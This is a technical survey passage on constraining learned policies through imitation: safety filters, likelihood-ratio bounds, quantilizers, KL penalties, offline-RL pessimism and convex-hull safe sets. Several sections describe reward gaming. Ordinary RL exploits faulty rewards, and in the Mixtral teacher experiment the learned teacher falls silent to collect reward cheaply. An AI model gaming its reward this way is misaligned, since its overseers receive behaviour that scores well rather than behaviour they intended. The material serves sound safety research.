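In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) use the filter during training instead. After each ordinary imitation step, their method takes several safety steps that pull the network's actions towards the nearest actions the filter would accept. The trained network drives without a filter. In their simulated car race, the filter accepts an action if, in a 15-step prediction, the car could then brake and steer to the centre line without leaving the track.

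| Driver | Filter while driving | Episodes with a violation | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert controller | No | 31 of 120 (25.8%) | 5.171 |
| Expert controller | Yes | 0 of 120 | 5.219 |
| Network trained on the expert | No | 55 of 360 (15.3%) | 5.144 |
| Network trained on the filtered expert | No | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 |
| Network trained with safety steps | No | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 |

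The expert broke the limits in about a quarter of its episodes, so its demonstrations were not safe in the sense that conservative methods require. Correcting them before training helped, but the network still went wrong in 6.7% of episodes. A network that copies safe actions imperfectly can drift into states where the copied actions no longer keep it safe.

The safety steps reduced violations from 15.3% to 1.0% without slowing the car. The usual alternative, adding a penalty for unsafe actions to the imitation loss, left violations in 5.8% of episodes at its best setting. The safety steps require extra computation during training.

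Cao and Borrelli prove that, under certain conditions, the network's actions become safe on the training states. The race did not meet those conditions, because the filter would have changed the action in only 6% to 7.5% of the states used for the safety steps. Most of each correction's effect was therefore on states that needed no correction.

The improvement seems to have come from the training data. As training went on, the network did more of the driving, and each state it visited was recorded with the action the expert would have taken there. A network that drives more safely visits different states, so it produces different training data. When Cao and Borrelli trained new networks by plain imitation on the data from a run with safety steps, 13 of 360 episodes had a violation, compared with 110 when they used data from an ordinary run.

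Even in principle, the proof covers only the training states, and the car can reach others on the track. Cao and Borrelli recommend keeping a filter as a fallback because it checks the states the car visits. With a well-trained network, the filter should rarely have to intervene, which would avoid much of the delay that Jung and colleagues saw when the policy and the filter repeatedly conflicted.

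## Limiting how far a policy departs from demonstrated behaviour

A learner can also stay close to its demonstrations by limiting how much more likely each behaviour becomes than it was under the demonstrator. If a careful driver rarely does anything dangerous, a learner that behaves in nearly the same way will rarely do so either. This method doesn't require defining a region in feature space or state space, choosing features, or guessing the form of the constraints, but it does require knowing or estimating how likely each behaviour was under the demonstrator.

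### The likelihood-ratio bound

Let $P_D(\tau)$ be the probability that the demonstrator produces trajectory $\tau$, and $P_\pi(\tau)$ the probability that the learner does. Suppose that for some $q$ between 0 and 1, no trajectory becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely. If $H$ is the set of harmful trajectories, then

$$P_\pi(H)=\sum_{\tau\in H}P_\pi(\tau)\le\sum_{\tau\in H}\frac{P_D(\tau)}{q}=\frac{P_D(H)}{q}.$$

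If the demonstrator causes harm on one trip in 10,000 and $q=0.1$, the learner causes it on at most one trip in 1,000. The same argument bounds the expected value of any nonnegative cost. The proof does not depend on what $H$ contains, so the bound covers harms that nobody thought of.

The limit has to apply to whole trajectories. A trajectory's probability is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's responses. If the environment is the same for the learner and the demonstrator, its part cancels:

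$$\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_D(\tau)}=\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_D(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

If a learner's probability of taking each action can be at most 1.1 times the demonstrator's, its probability of a given sequence of 100 actions can still be $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, times the demonstrator's. Suppose a driver checks the mirror with a probability of 1/11 each second. A learner that never checks stays within the limit, because it raises the probability of not checking from 10/11 to 1, a ratio of 1.1. The driver would go 100 seconds without checking on about one trip in 13,800, while the learner would do so on every trip. If harm has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the demonstrator, a factor of 13,800 puts the bound on the learner's probability of harm above 1, which makes it useless. Keeping the total factor to 10 over 100 steps would require a limit of about 1.023 per step.

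### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is an agent design based on this bound. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, presents it as an alternative to agents that maximise a reward. A $q$-quantilizer ranks behaviours by reward and keeps the best ones until they make up a share $q$ of the demonstrator's total probability. It then picks one at random, in proportion to how likely the demonstrator was to choose it. With 1,000 recorded trips and $q=0.1$, it picks one of the fastest 100.

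The ratio limit caps each behaviour's probability at $P_D(\tau)/q$, so a policy maximises expected reward by giving the highest-ranked behaviours their maximum probability until the total reaches one. Expected harm rises by the full factor of $1/q$ only if all the dangerous trips are among those selected. If danger is unrelated to speed, selecting the fastest trips does not increase expected harm.

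The guarantee fails if benefits can offset harms in the demonstrator's average. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, divides what the designer cares about into a reward that the learner receives and an implicit part that it does not. If the demonstrator's average on the implicit part is at least $-k$, and no behaviour scores above $c$ on it, the quantilizer's average is at least

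$$-\frac{k}{q}-\frac{(1-q)\,c}{q}.$$

With $c=0$, this is the bound derived above. Suppose one drive in ten frightens pedestrians and scores −9, while the other nine are courteous and score +1. The average is zero, so the demonstrator looks harmless. If the frightening drives are the fastest, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses only those drives and scores −9, exactly as the formula allows. The formula gives no guarantee unless the implicit part has an upper limit.

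Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a deliberately faulty reward. For example, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, when the real aim was to stay up and move forward. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the faulty reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. They also did substantially better than plain imitation on the hopping robot, with $q=0.01$, but somewhat worse than it on the other two tasks. These quantilizers were neural networks that imitated the best-scoring recordings, so they only approximated the distribution in the definition. Strict selection also leaves little to learn from, since the top 1% of the 380 recordings for one task, video pinball, is about four recordings.

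Repeated use weakens the bound too. A learner that quantilizes separately at each of 100 decisions, with $q=0.1$, may make a trajectory $10^{100}$ times as likely as it is under the demonstrated behaviour. The learner should therefore quantilize over whole trajectories. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for sequential problems in which the hidden harm is an unknown penalty term in the reward.

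Even for a single selection, the bound can become too weak to be useful. To reach a behaviour that the demonstrator produces once in a million trips, the learner needs a $q$ of about one in a million, and the bound is then useless unless harm was much rarer than that. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing the output of a generative model adds little capability for the resources it takes, and that a bigger model would probably be a better use of them. A reply in the same discussion is that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of agent, not safer than a generative model.

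*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where the trusted distribution comes from and how to choose the acceptable risk. A designer who keeps lowering $q$ may see performance improve steadily until the system suddenly fails.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, choose the limit from data. They start with recordings of a policy known to be safe enough, including any violations it caused, and weight each recording by the likelihood ratio, so a violation that the new policy would make five times as likely counts five times. The method requires every candidate it has evaluated so far to satisfy the user's risk tolerance, with an allowance for limited data, because choosing the policy that departs furthest from the safe one with an acceptable estimate would favour policies whose estimated risk happens to be too low. The procedure keeps the expected loss within the tolerance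 for a finite sample, provided the environment stays the same.

The resulting limit can be much looser than the worst-case bound because the data show whether the new policy favours harmful behaviour. But perfectly safe demonstrations contain no violations to reweight, so the estimated risk is zero for every policy. Only the allowance for limited data then restricts how far the learner can depart from the demonstrations.

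### Limits on the average ratio

Many reinforcement learning systems limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a trusted policy instead of the largest ratio. This is the average logarithm of the ratio under the learner's own behaviour:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\pi\Vert P_D)=\sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,\ln\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_D(\tau)}.$$

A ratio limit of 10 keeps the KL divergence below $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), but limiting the divergence to 2.3 nats is a far weaker constraint. If harm has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the demonstrator, the ratio limit keeps the learner's probability of harm to at most 1 in 1,000, while the KL limit allows it to rise to 32%. This is possible because the learner can use all of the allowed divergence on the harmful behaviour and otherwise act as the demonstrator did.

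The direction of the divergence also matters. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, limit the divergence from the demonstrator to the learner, $\mathrm{KL}(P_D\Vert P_\pi)$, because they can estimate it from recordings alone. This divergence penalises the learner for neglecting what the demonstrator did. Suppose the learner copies the demonstrator 99% of the time and otherwise crashes, which the demonstrator never does. The divergence is only 0.01 nats in this direction but infinite in the other. A small value limits how far an ordinary expected cost can rise, but it gives little protection against a rare disaster.

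### When the trusted policy is itself a prediction

In practice, the learner rarely has the demonstrator's true probabilities, so it uses a model trained to predict the demonstrator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL penalty towards such a model can fail to prevent behaviour the demonstrator would never show. Training makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{demonstrator}\Vert\text{model})$ small and the penalty makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{learner}\Vert\text{model})$ small, but $\mathrm{KL}(\text{learner}\Vert\text{demonstrator})$ can still be large. For example, if the demonstrator never crashes, and the model and learner both give a crash a probability of 1% but otherwise match the demonstrator's relative probabilities, the first two divergences are at most about 0.01 nats and the third is infinite.

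Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator, with more weight on shorter ones. One hypothesis might be that the demonstrator always drives carefully. A longer one is that the demonstrator drives carefully until it first snows and then does whatever maximises the learner's reward. If it has never snowed, every recording fits both hypotheses equally well, so the imitator cannot rule out the second and can only give it less weight because it is longer.

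If describing the snow, the reward and the switch takes 30 extra bits, the rival hypothesis keeps about a billionth of the other's weight. A learner that waits for snow and then maximises reward therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about 30 bits, or 21 nats, in total, however long it continues. More data about careful driving in dry weather doesn't change this calculation. It can only reduce the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

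The danger also requires a reward faulty enough that nearly maximising it is bad, a learner capable enough to find a policy that does so, and a KL budget large enough to allow the switch to that policy. The ideal imitator is impossible to compute, and real networks resemble it only to an unknown degree.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in a language model, Mixtral. A learner played a teacher chatting with a student, which Mixtral simulated, and received reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Unmodified Mixtral also served as the imitator. Each conversation had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used almost none.

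With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even this share of real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student, so the learner had probably moved further from the human demonstrators than from the model, though they didn't measure this directly. The experiment supports the claim that a learner can push an imitator into a simple, unusual pattern with little divergence, but it doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple.

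A strict ratio limit would offer much more protection here. If the imitator gives the switch a probability of one in a billion, a ratio limit of 10 caps the learner's probability at one in 100 million, whereas a KL budget of 2.3 nats would allow 13%. The ratio limit still inherits the imitator's mistakes. If the imitator assigns a probability of 1% to a crash, the learner may crash on 10% of trips.

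Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy that is close to a set-membership method. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator assigns, rather than averaging the hypotheses. If the true hypothesis is among them, no action gets more probability than the demonstrator gave it, so a limit on KL divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the demonstrator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) had introduced the imitator, which asks for help with the remaining probability. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, nobody knew how to approximate it for a large model, so they could not test the remedy.

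*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examines how neural imitators can also become overconfident away from their training data. The KL penalty then pulls the learner strongly towards what may be an arbitrary guess.

In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the approach stops working once people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another answered that anyone who can extend a reward to new situations can probably extend a notion of normal behaviour too. The reply was that rewards extend further, because someone can judge that malaria has been cured without recognising the steps that cured it. This seems right, and Cohen and colleagues accept that their remedy would limit superhuman performance. But the objection is about performance lost to caution, and it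 does not show that the ordinary KL penalty is any safer.

### Pessimism about missing actions

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings, had already developed practical forms of pessimism. Many of their methods estimate $Q(s,a)$, the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, by moving it towards

$$r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

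where $s'$ is the next state. The maximum favours overestimates. Suppose ten actions are all worth zero, and each estimate is too high or too low by 1 with equal probability. The highest estimate is then +1 in all but one case in 1,024. If the recordings contain an action, its recorded outcomes can correct the error. Nothing corrects the estimate for a missing action, so the policy comes to prefer it, and the error spreads to the values of earlier states.

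Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) uses a generative model to restrict the choice to actions similar to the recorded ones. This is a support constraint, since the support of a distribution is the set of things it can produce. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from 2020, lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data. Both methods protect against errors in the learner's own estimates, but not necessarily against harm. If the recordings include a dangerous shortcut with a high reward, neither method discourages the learner from taking it. When all the recorded behaviour is safe, however, staying close to it can substitute for the unknown constraints.

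*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* applies this idea in a method called SafeQIL. The learner knows the task's reward but not the safety costs. A classifier estimates $\phi(s)$, the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations and not from the learner's own runs. Leaving out some details of the training, the learner values each step at

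$$\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\ln\phi(s).$$

With a task reward of 1, the learner receives 0.89 for a step from a familiar state with $\phi=0.9$ and −1.97 for a step from an unfamiliar state with $\phi=0.1$. Because the penalty applies to states, every action in an unfamiliar state is rated poorly. But actions that lead back to familiar states are rated higher than those that lead further away, so the learner learns to recover.

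SafeQIL also sets a soft ceiling on values in unfamiliar states. It finds a matching demonstrated state, estimates the value of what the demonstrator did there, and penalises any higher estimate for the unfamiliar state. It matches states by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their magnitudes. A theorem establishes that undemonstrated actions are worth no more than the nearest demonstrated ones if each state is judged either safe or unsafe, but the algorithm uses probabilities instead, for which the inequality may fail. A low value also only discourages an action and doesn't limit how often it occurs.

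The SafeQIL experiments used four simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. For each task, a person recorded 40 demonstrations with a keyboard, none of which incurred any safety cost. Each method then trained in the simulator with three random seeds and ran 40 test episodes. The table gives average reward followed by average safety cost.

| Task | Human | SAC (ignores safety) | SafeQIL | VICRL (infers constraints) | SAC-GAIL (imitates) |
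|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 7.2 / 44.8 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 11.9 / 34.0 |
| Press buttons with a car | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 0.1 / 98.2 |
| Push an object with a car | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 0.8 / 88.0 |

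SafeQIL's costs were 30% to 92% lower than those of SAC, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. But none of the learned policies was nearly as safe as the human demonstrator, who also earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks. The results also varied a lot. On the button task, SafeQIL's cost of 70.1 had a standard deviation of 73.0 across the three seeds.

Tests on the goal task suggest that the penalty for unfamiliar states does more than the ceiling. The average cost rose from 34.2 to 45.0 without the penalty and fell to 29.0 without the ceiling, although the results were less consistent when the ceiling was removed.

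SafeQIL and the methods it was compared with generally performed worse with more demonstrations. With eight times as many demonstrations on the goal task, SafeQIL's average cost plus one standard deviation was slightly higher than SAC's. The researchers suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted between recording sessions, so that similar states were paired with conflicting actions. By contrast, adding a safe demonstration to a convex hull never makes the hull less safe.

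### Compared with the convex hull

None of the recorded drivers went straight on at the junction, so going straight has zero probability under their behaviour, and no choice of $q$ permits it. The hull permits it if the features leave out the direction of travel. A likelihood limit in effect treats every detail of a trajectory as relevant to safety, so it is a poor choice for a learner with a new task.

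It can also permit policies outside the hull. Take the driver who spends 0.3 of the drive speeding on average, and suppose this driver speeds for 0.6 of the time on half the trips and not at all on the others. With $q=0.5$, the learner may copy only the fast trips. It then speeds for 0.6 of the time, which is outside the hull and well above the real limit of 0.35. (If traffic determined which trips were fast, the learner could not select them, because its policy doesn't control the traffic.)

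For a likelihood limit to be conservative, the demonstrator's expected cost must be at most $q$ times the threshold, which is stricter than requiring the demonstrations to be safe. With $q=0.1$ and a threshold of 0.35, the cost can be at most 0.035, so a driver who speeds 3% of the time leaves enough margin, but one who speeds 10% of the time does not. For a hard constraint, a demonstrator whose expected cost is exactly zero leaves enough margin for any $q$, since multiplying zero by $1/q$ still gives zero.

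The likelihood limit can cover rules that depend on features nobody listed, such as the presence of a school. If the drivers always slowed down near schools, and the recorded states include enough detail to recognise a school, the learner remains unlikely to speed past one.

A learner can apply both limits, so that the likelihood limit curbs harms that the hull's features don't capture. But the learner would then rule out everything that either limit rules out, including going straight on.

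## How many demonstrations are needed

Limited data cause two kinds of error. Measurement error occurs when the learner misjudges what the demonstrators did. It threatens safety because the inferred safe set can then extend beyond the true one. Coverage error occurs when the demonstrators leave much safe behaviour unshown. The learner then needlessly avoids that behaviour, which does not threaten safety. More recordings of the same demonstrators reduce measurement error, and more varied demonstrators reduce coverage error.

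### Measurement error

The hull's safety proof uses exact feature expectations, but in practice the learner only has averages over recorded trips. Suppose a rule allows speeding at most 35% of the time, and a driver speeds 34% of the time on average but 37% of the time in the recordings. The driver is safe, but the learner will permit policies that break the rule.

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of this. For $n$ independent measurements between 0 and $R$, the probability that their average exceeds the expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2/R^2)$. If a cost is between 0 and 1 at every step, its discounted total is at most $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$, so $R=1/(1-\gamma)$. With $m$ constraints and $k$ demonstrated policies, $mk$ averages could be too high. The chance that any of them is too high by $\varepsilon$ is at most $mk\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2)$,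 which is no more than $\delta$ if each policy has

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\log(mk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

trajectories. A policy in the estimated hull then exceeds each limit by at most $\varepsilon$, because a weighted average of the points also averages their errors.

For example, with 4 constraints, 20 policies, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 1,476 trajectories per policy, or almost 30,000 in total. Discounted costs run from 0 to 10 here, so the permitted error is 5% of the range. Reducing it to 1% would take 25 times as many trajectories.

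Lindner and colleagues state a theorem that requires fewer trajectories, $n>d\log(mk/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma))$, where $d$ is the number of features. With $d=4$, this gives about 590 in the example. The number is lower because the proof misapplies McDiarmid's inequality. The inequality uses the squares of the amounts by which each trajectory can change the average, but the proof does not square them.

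A simple case shows that the theorem's number can be too small. With one feature, one constraint, one policy and the same $\gamma$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the theorem gives 60 trajectories. Suppose the demonstrator tosses a fair coin at the start, then incurs a cost of 1 at every step if it lands heads and no cost if it lands tails. The expected total cost is 5, and suppose the limit is also 5. The estimate exceeds 5.5 if at least 34 of the 60 tosses come up heads. The probability of this is 18%, but it should be at most 5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives 600 trajectories, although about 270 would be enough in this case. The theorem's number is sufficient when $d(1-\gamma)\ge 1$, but long-horizon problems with few features don't meet that condition.

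The formula also shows that adding demonstrators can make an estimated hull less safe. Each new demonstrator is another chance for an average to come out too high, and the hull expands to include the most extreme average. The required number of demonstrations per policy grows only logarithmically with the number of policies, from 1,476 for 20 policies to 2,397 for 2,000.

### The guaranteed hull

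An allowance of $\varepsilon$ still permits small violations, and the formula requires the number of constraints, which the learner does not know. Lindner and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids both problems. The learner puts a confidence region $\mathcal{C}_i$ around each demonstrator's estimated features and permits only the points that lie in the hull wherever in these regions the true features are:

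$$\hat{\mathcal{S}}=\bigcap_{x_1\in\mathcal{C}_1,\dots,x_k\in\mathcal{C}_k}\mathrm{conv}(x_1,\dots,x_k).$$

This intersection is the guaranteed hull, and computing it is a set-membership method applied to the features. If every region contains the true value, the true hull is one of the hulls being intersected, so it contains the guaranteed hull.

For regions of different sizes, the known algorithms are efficient only in two or three dimensions. However, if every region is a box that extends $\eta$ in each direction from the estimate, there is a shortcut. A point $p$ is outside one of the possible hulls exactly when, for some direction $a$, every box contains a point $x$ with $a^{\top}x<a^{\top}p$. It follows that $p$ is in the guaranteed hull exactly when the whole box of half-width $\eta$ around $p$ fits inside the estimated hull. The learner therefore only has to move each facet inwards,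 replacing $a^{\top}x\le b$ with

$$a^{\top}x\le b-\eta\sum_i|a_i|.$$

For the drivers at (0.1, 0.3), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), the constraints become $x_1\ge 0.1+\eta$, $x_2\ge 0.1+\eta$ and $x_1+x_2\le 0.4-2\eta$. The table shows how many trips per driver are enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, for all six estimates to be within $\eta$ of their true values with 95% confidence. It also shows how much of the original triangle remains.

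| Error $\eta$ in each feature | Trips per driver | Share of the triangle that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,097 | 0% |
| 0.02 | 6,851 | 36% |
| 0.01 | 27,404 | 64% |
| 0.005 | 109,613 | 81% |

So more than a thousand trips per driver may not be enough to permit anything beyond a single point. Hoeffding's inequality holds even for drivers who, on each trip, speed either the whole time or not at all, and real drivers are probably more consistent. If a driver's share of speeding varies from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 0.05, the usual normal approximation suggests about 44 trips are enough for $\eta=0.02$.

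Knowing that the features are costs also helps, because it removes the lower limits. With $\eta=0.05$, the learner can still permit $x_1\le 0.25$, $x_2\le 0.25$ and $x_1+x_2\le 0.3$. This is 35% of the area the real rules allow, compared with 57% when the features are exact.

Neither improvement helps with events that must never happen. If no recorded driver collided, every estimate of the collision feature is zero and the hull is flat in that direction, so moving its facets inwards leaves an empty set. Treating collisions as a cost gives a limit of $-\eta$, which no policy can meet. The data don't justify a limit of zero either, because a finite number of trips can't show that a driver never crashes. After 1,000 trips without a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a crash per trip is about 3 in 1,000.

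### One recording per person

All these numbers are based on the assumption that each driver makes repeated trips with the same policy, but in practice a person often supplies only one recording. With a single trip per driver, the error $\eta$ in the example above would be 1.66 for features that only range from 0 to 1, so the confidence regions would exclude nothing. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest additional assumptions, such as that the environment is deterministic or that every recorded trajectory is safe.

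If every recorded trajectory is safe by itself, each one's cost is within the limit, and the learner can use its features as an exact safe point, with no measurement error. This assumption is stronger than assuming the driver is safe on average, but it still guarantees safety only on average. A policy in the hull of such trajectories has an expected cost within the limit, though some of its runs may exceed it.

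The learner can also pool recordings from different people. Suppose several thousand drivers supply one trip each, and the learner sorts the trips into three groups by destination. Each group's average features estimate the average of many safe policies, which is itself a safe point in feature space. Hoeffding's inequality requires only that the trips be independent, so the learner can treat the groups as three demonstrators with thousands of trips each. The resulting hull is smaller, because group averages are less extreme than the features of individual drivers. But the learner must not sort the trips by their costs. A group of the fastest trips would include many drivers who happened to be faster than usual, so its average would overstate their usual speed.

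### Optimal demonstrators

Suppose the features are exact, so only coverage error remains. Lindner and colleagues measure it by regret, which is the best return in the true safe set minus the best return in the hull. They assume that rewards are weighted sums of the features, that every demonstrator is exactly optimal, and that new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' tasks. Apart from ties, the best safe policy for each task is then at a corner of the true safe set. The learner has no regret on a new task if some demonstrator's policy is at the best corner for that task.

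Let $P(v)$ be the probability that a random task leads to corner $v$. The probability that the new task requires $v$ and that all $k$ demonstrators missed it is $P(v)(1-P(v))^k$, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{regret}>0)\ \le\ \sum_v P(v)\,(1-P(v))^k.$$

With $N$ corners, it is enough to make each term at most $\delta/N$. Corners with $P(v)\le\delta/N$ satisfy this automatically, and the others do once

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-\delta/N)}.$$

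With five corners and $\delta=0.1$, this gives 194 demonstrations.

About a tenth of that number is enough, because corners that tasks often require are likely to appear among the demonstrations, and missing a rarely required corner seldom matters. The function $p(1-p)^k$ is largest at $p=1/(k+1)$, where it is less than $1/(ek)$, so the sum over all $N$ corners is less than $N/(ek)$. With five corners, 19 demonstrations bring the sum below 0.1.

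The number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features. If the safe set is a box with an upper and a lower limit on each of 10 features, it has 1,024 corners, and the improved bound is 3,768 demonstrations. With 20 features, the box has over a million corners and the bound is about 3.9 million. Other sets can have more corners than a box, up to 4,004 for a set with 20 flat faces in ten dimensions. But only the corners that tasks lead to count, so if there are just five kinds of trip, 19 demonstrations are enough however many features the learner uses.

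### Nearly optimal demonstrators

Few people drive optimally, so Lindner and colleagues also analyse Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, who are more likely to choose safe policies with higher returns. A parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly they prefer them. The theorem says that the regret is zero with probability at least $1-\delta$ once

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log\!\big(1-e^{-\beta d/(1-\gamma)}\big)}.$$

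This can't be right when policies vary continuously. The proof derives a lower bound on the probability density at a corner and then uses it as the probability of choosing exactly that corner, but that probability is zero.

Suppose the task is a single choice between two actions, the only feature is the probability $p$ of choosing the first action, and every $p$ is safe. With $\beta=0.01$, demonstrators choose $p$ almost uniformly between 0 and 1. If the new task rewards the first action, the best policy is $p=1$, which no demonstrator will choose exactly. The learner's regret is therefore always positive, and after $k$ demonstrations it averages about $1/(k+1)$. Yet for $\delta=0.1$, the theorem implies that one demonstration is enough for zero regret with 90% probability.

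Regret still tends to zero as demonstrations accumulate, because every neighbourhood of a corner has positive probability and so the hull eventually gets arbitrarily close to each corner. If there are only $M$ possible policies, including the corners, the finite bound also holds once the exponential in its formula is divided by $M$. Even then the bound is of little practical use. With $\beta=1$, four features, $\gamma=0.9$ and five corners, it requires about $10^{18}$ demonstrations before the division by $M$.

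### Random polytopes

To see how quickly such a hull grows, we can use results about random polytopes, the convex hulls of randomly chosen points. The central result is an identity that Efron proved in 1965. Let $K_n$ be the hull of $n$ points drawn independently from a distribution $\mu$, and let $N_n$ be its number of corners. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-\mu(K_n)\big]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_{n+1}]}{n+1}.$$

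The left-hand side is the probability that the next point falls outside the hull. For a learner, this is the chance that it rejects a safe policy drawn from the same population as the demonstrators' policies.

*Adaptive estimation of convex and polytopal support* (2013) proves this by drawing $n+1$ points and leaving out one at a time. Unless points coincide or happen to line up, a point is outside the hull of the other $n$ exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all $n+1$. The expected number of such points is therefore $\mathbb{E}[N_{n+1}]$. By symmetry, each point is equally likely to be a corner, so the last point falls outside the hull of the first $n$ with probability $\mathbb{E}[N_{n+1}]/(n+1)$.

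*Uniform deviation and moment inequalities for random polytopes with general densities* (2017) notes that $\mu$ can be any probability distribution. If points can repeat, the left-hand side is still no larger than the right, by the same argument. *The Duality of the Volumes and the Numbers of Vertices* (2021) extends the identity to several new points at once.

The identity lets a learner estimate its coverage error. If 40 of its 200 demonstrations are corners of their hull, it can be expected to refuse about a fifth of new policies of the same kind. For uniformly distributed points, the probability that a new point falls outside the hull equals the share of the volume that the hull leaves out. *Efron's Mean Volume Formula in Higher Dimensions* (2023) uses this version of the identity. Barber and colleagues tested Quickhull on 10,000 random points in a cube. About 125 of them were corners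 of the hull, so the hull left out about 1.25% of the cube.

The missing volume shrinks at a rate that depends on the shape of the true safe set. According to *Uniform Behaviors of Random Polytopes under the Hausdorff Metric* (2015), the expected missing share for $n$ uniform points in $d$ dimensions is at least of order $(\ln n)^{d-1}/n$ and at most of order $n^{-2/(d+1)}$. Sets with flat faces have the first rate, which is faster, and smoothly rounded sets have the second. In a rounded set, halving the missing volume takes about 5.7 times as many points in four dimensions and about 45 times as many in ten.

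Better-placed demonstrations would not improve this rate for smooth sets. *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets* (2017) reports that, for large $n$, the random hull does nearly as well as the best polytope inside the set with the same number of corners.

### Too many features

In high dimensions, a hull contains almost nothing unless it has an enormous number of corners. Suppose the true safe set is a ball of radius 1 around the origin, and take any points $x_1,\dots,x_N$ in it. If $y=\sum_i\lambda_i x_i$ is in their hull, then

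$$\lVert y\rVert^2=\sum_i\lambda_i\,x_i^{\top}y\ \le\ \max_i x_i^{\top}y.$$

So $x_i^{\top}y\ge\lVert y\rVert^2$ for some $i$, which means that $y$ is within $\lVert x_i\rVert/2$ of $x_i/2$. Every point of the hull therefore lies in one of $N$ balls of radius at most ½. Each ball has at most $1/2^d$ of the volume of the original ball, so the hull fills at most $N/2^d$ of that volume.

With 20 features, 1,000 demonstrations cover less than 0.1% of the ball, and covering half of it would take more than 500,000. These limits hold wherever in the ball the demonstrations lie, so choosing them carefully does not help. This is a strong reason to use only the features that the rules depend on.

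Still, a small volume need not mean poor performance. Suppose 1,000 demonstrators act optimally in this 20-dimensional ball, each on a task that rewards movement in one random direction. Their demonstrations are then random points on the surface. For a new random task, the best point in the hull typically gets about 65% of the way from the centre to the best safe policy. That is a substantial loss, but far less than the figure of 0.1% suggests. Efron's identity gives an even worse figure here, a 100% chance that the next demonstration falls outside the hull, because every demonstration on the surface is a corner.

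### When the form of the constraints is known

The learner needs far fewer demonstrations when the constraints are known to have a simple form, such as a separate cap on each of $d$ features. The learner sets each cap at the highest value any demonstrator reached, so it refuses a new safe policy only if that policy exceeds every demonstrated one on some feature. Among $n+1$ policies, at most $d$ can have the single highest value on some feature, so by the leave-one-out argument the probability of refusal is at most $d/(n+1)$. With 20 features and 1,000 demonstrations, this bound is about 2% for any distribution of demonstrators.

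Setting the caps this way is an example of the closure algorithm, which returns the smallest set in a given family that contains all the safe examples. Such a set always exists if the family is intersection-closed, meaning the intersection of sets in the family is also in the family. The result is the guaranteed safe set for that family.

*PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) notes that unsafe examples make no difference to this algorithm's answer. To keep the probability of refusal below $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, it needs a number of examples of order

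$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\Big(D+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\Big),$$

where $D$ is the family's VC dimension. An earlier analysis by Auer and Ortner had an extra factor of $\log D$. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) removes it for every intersection-closed family and shows that the resulting bound is the best possible up to constants.

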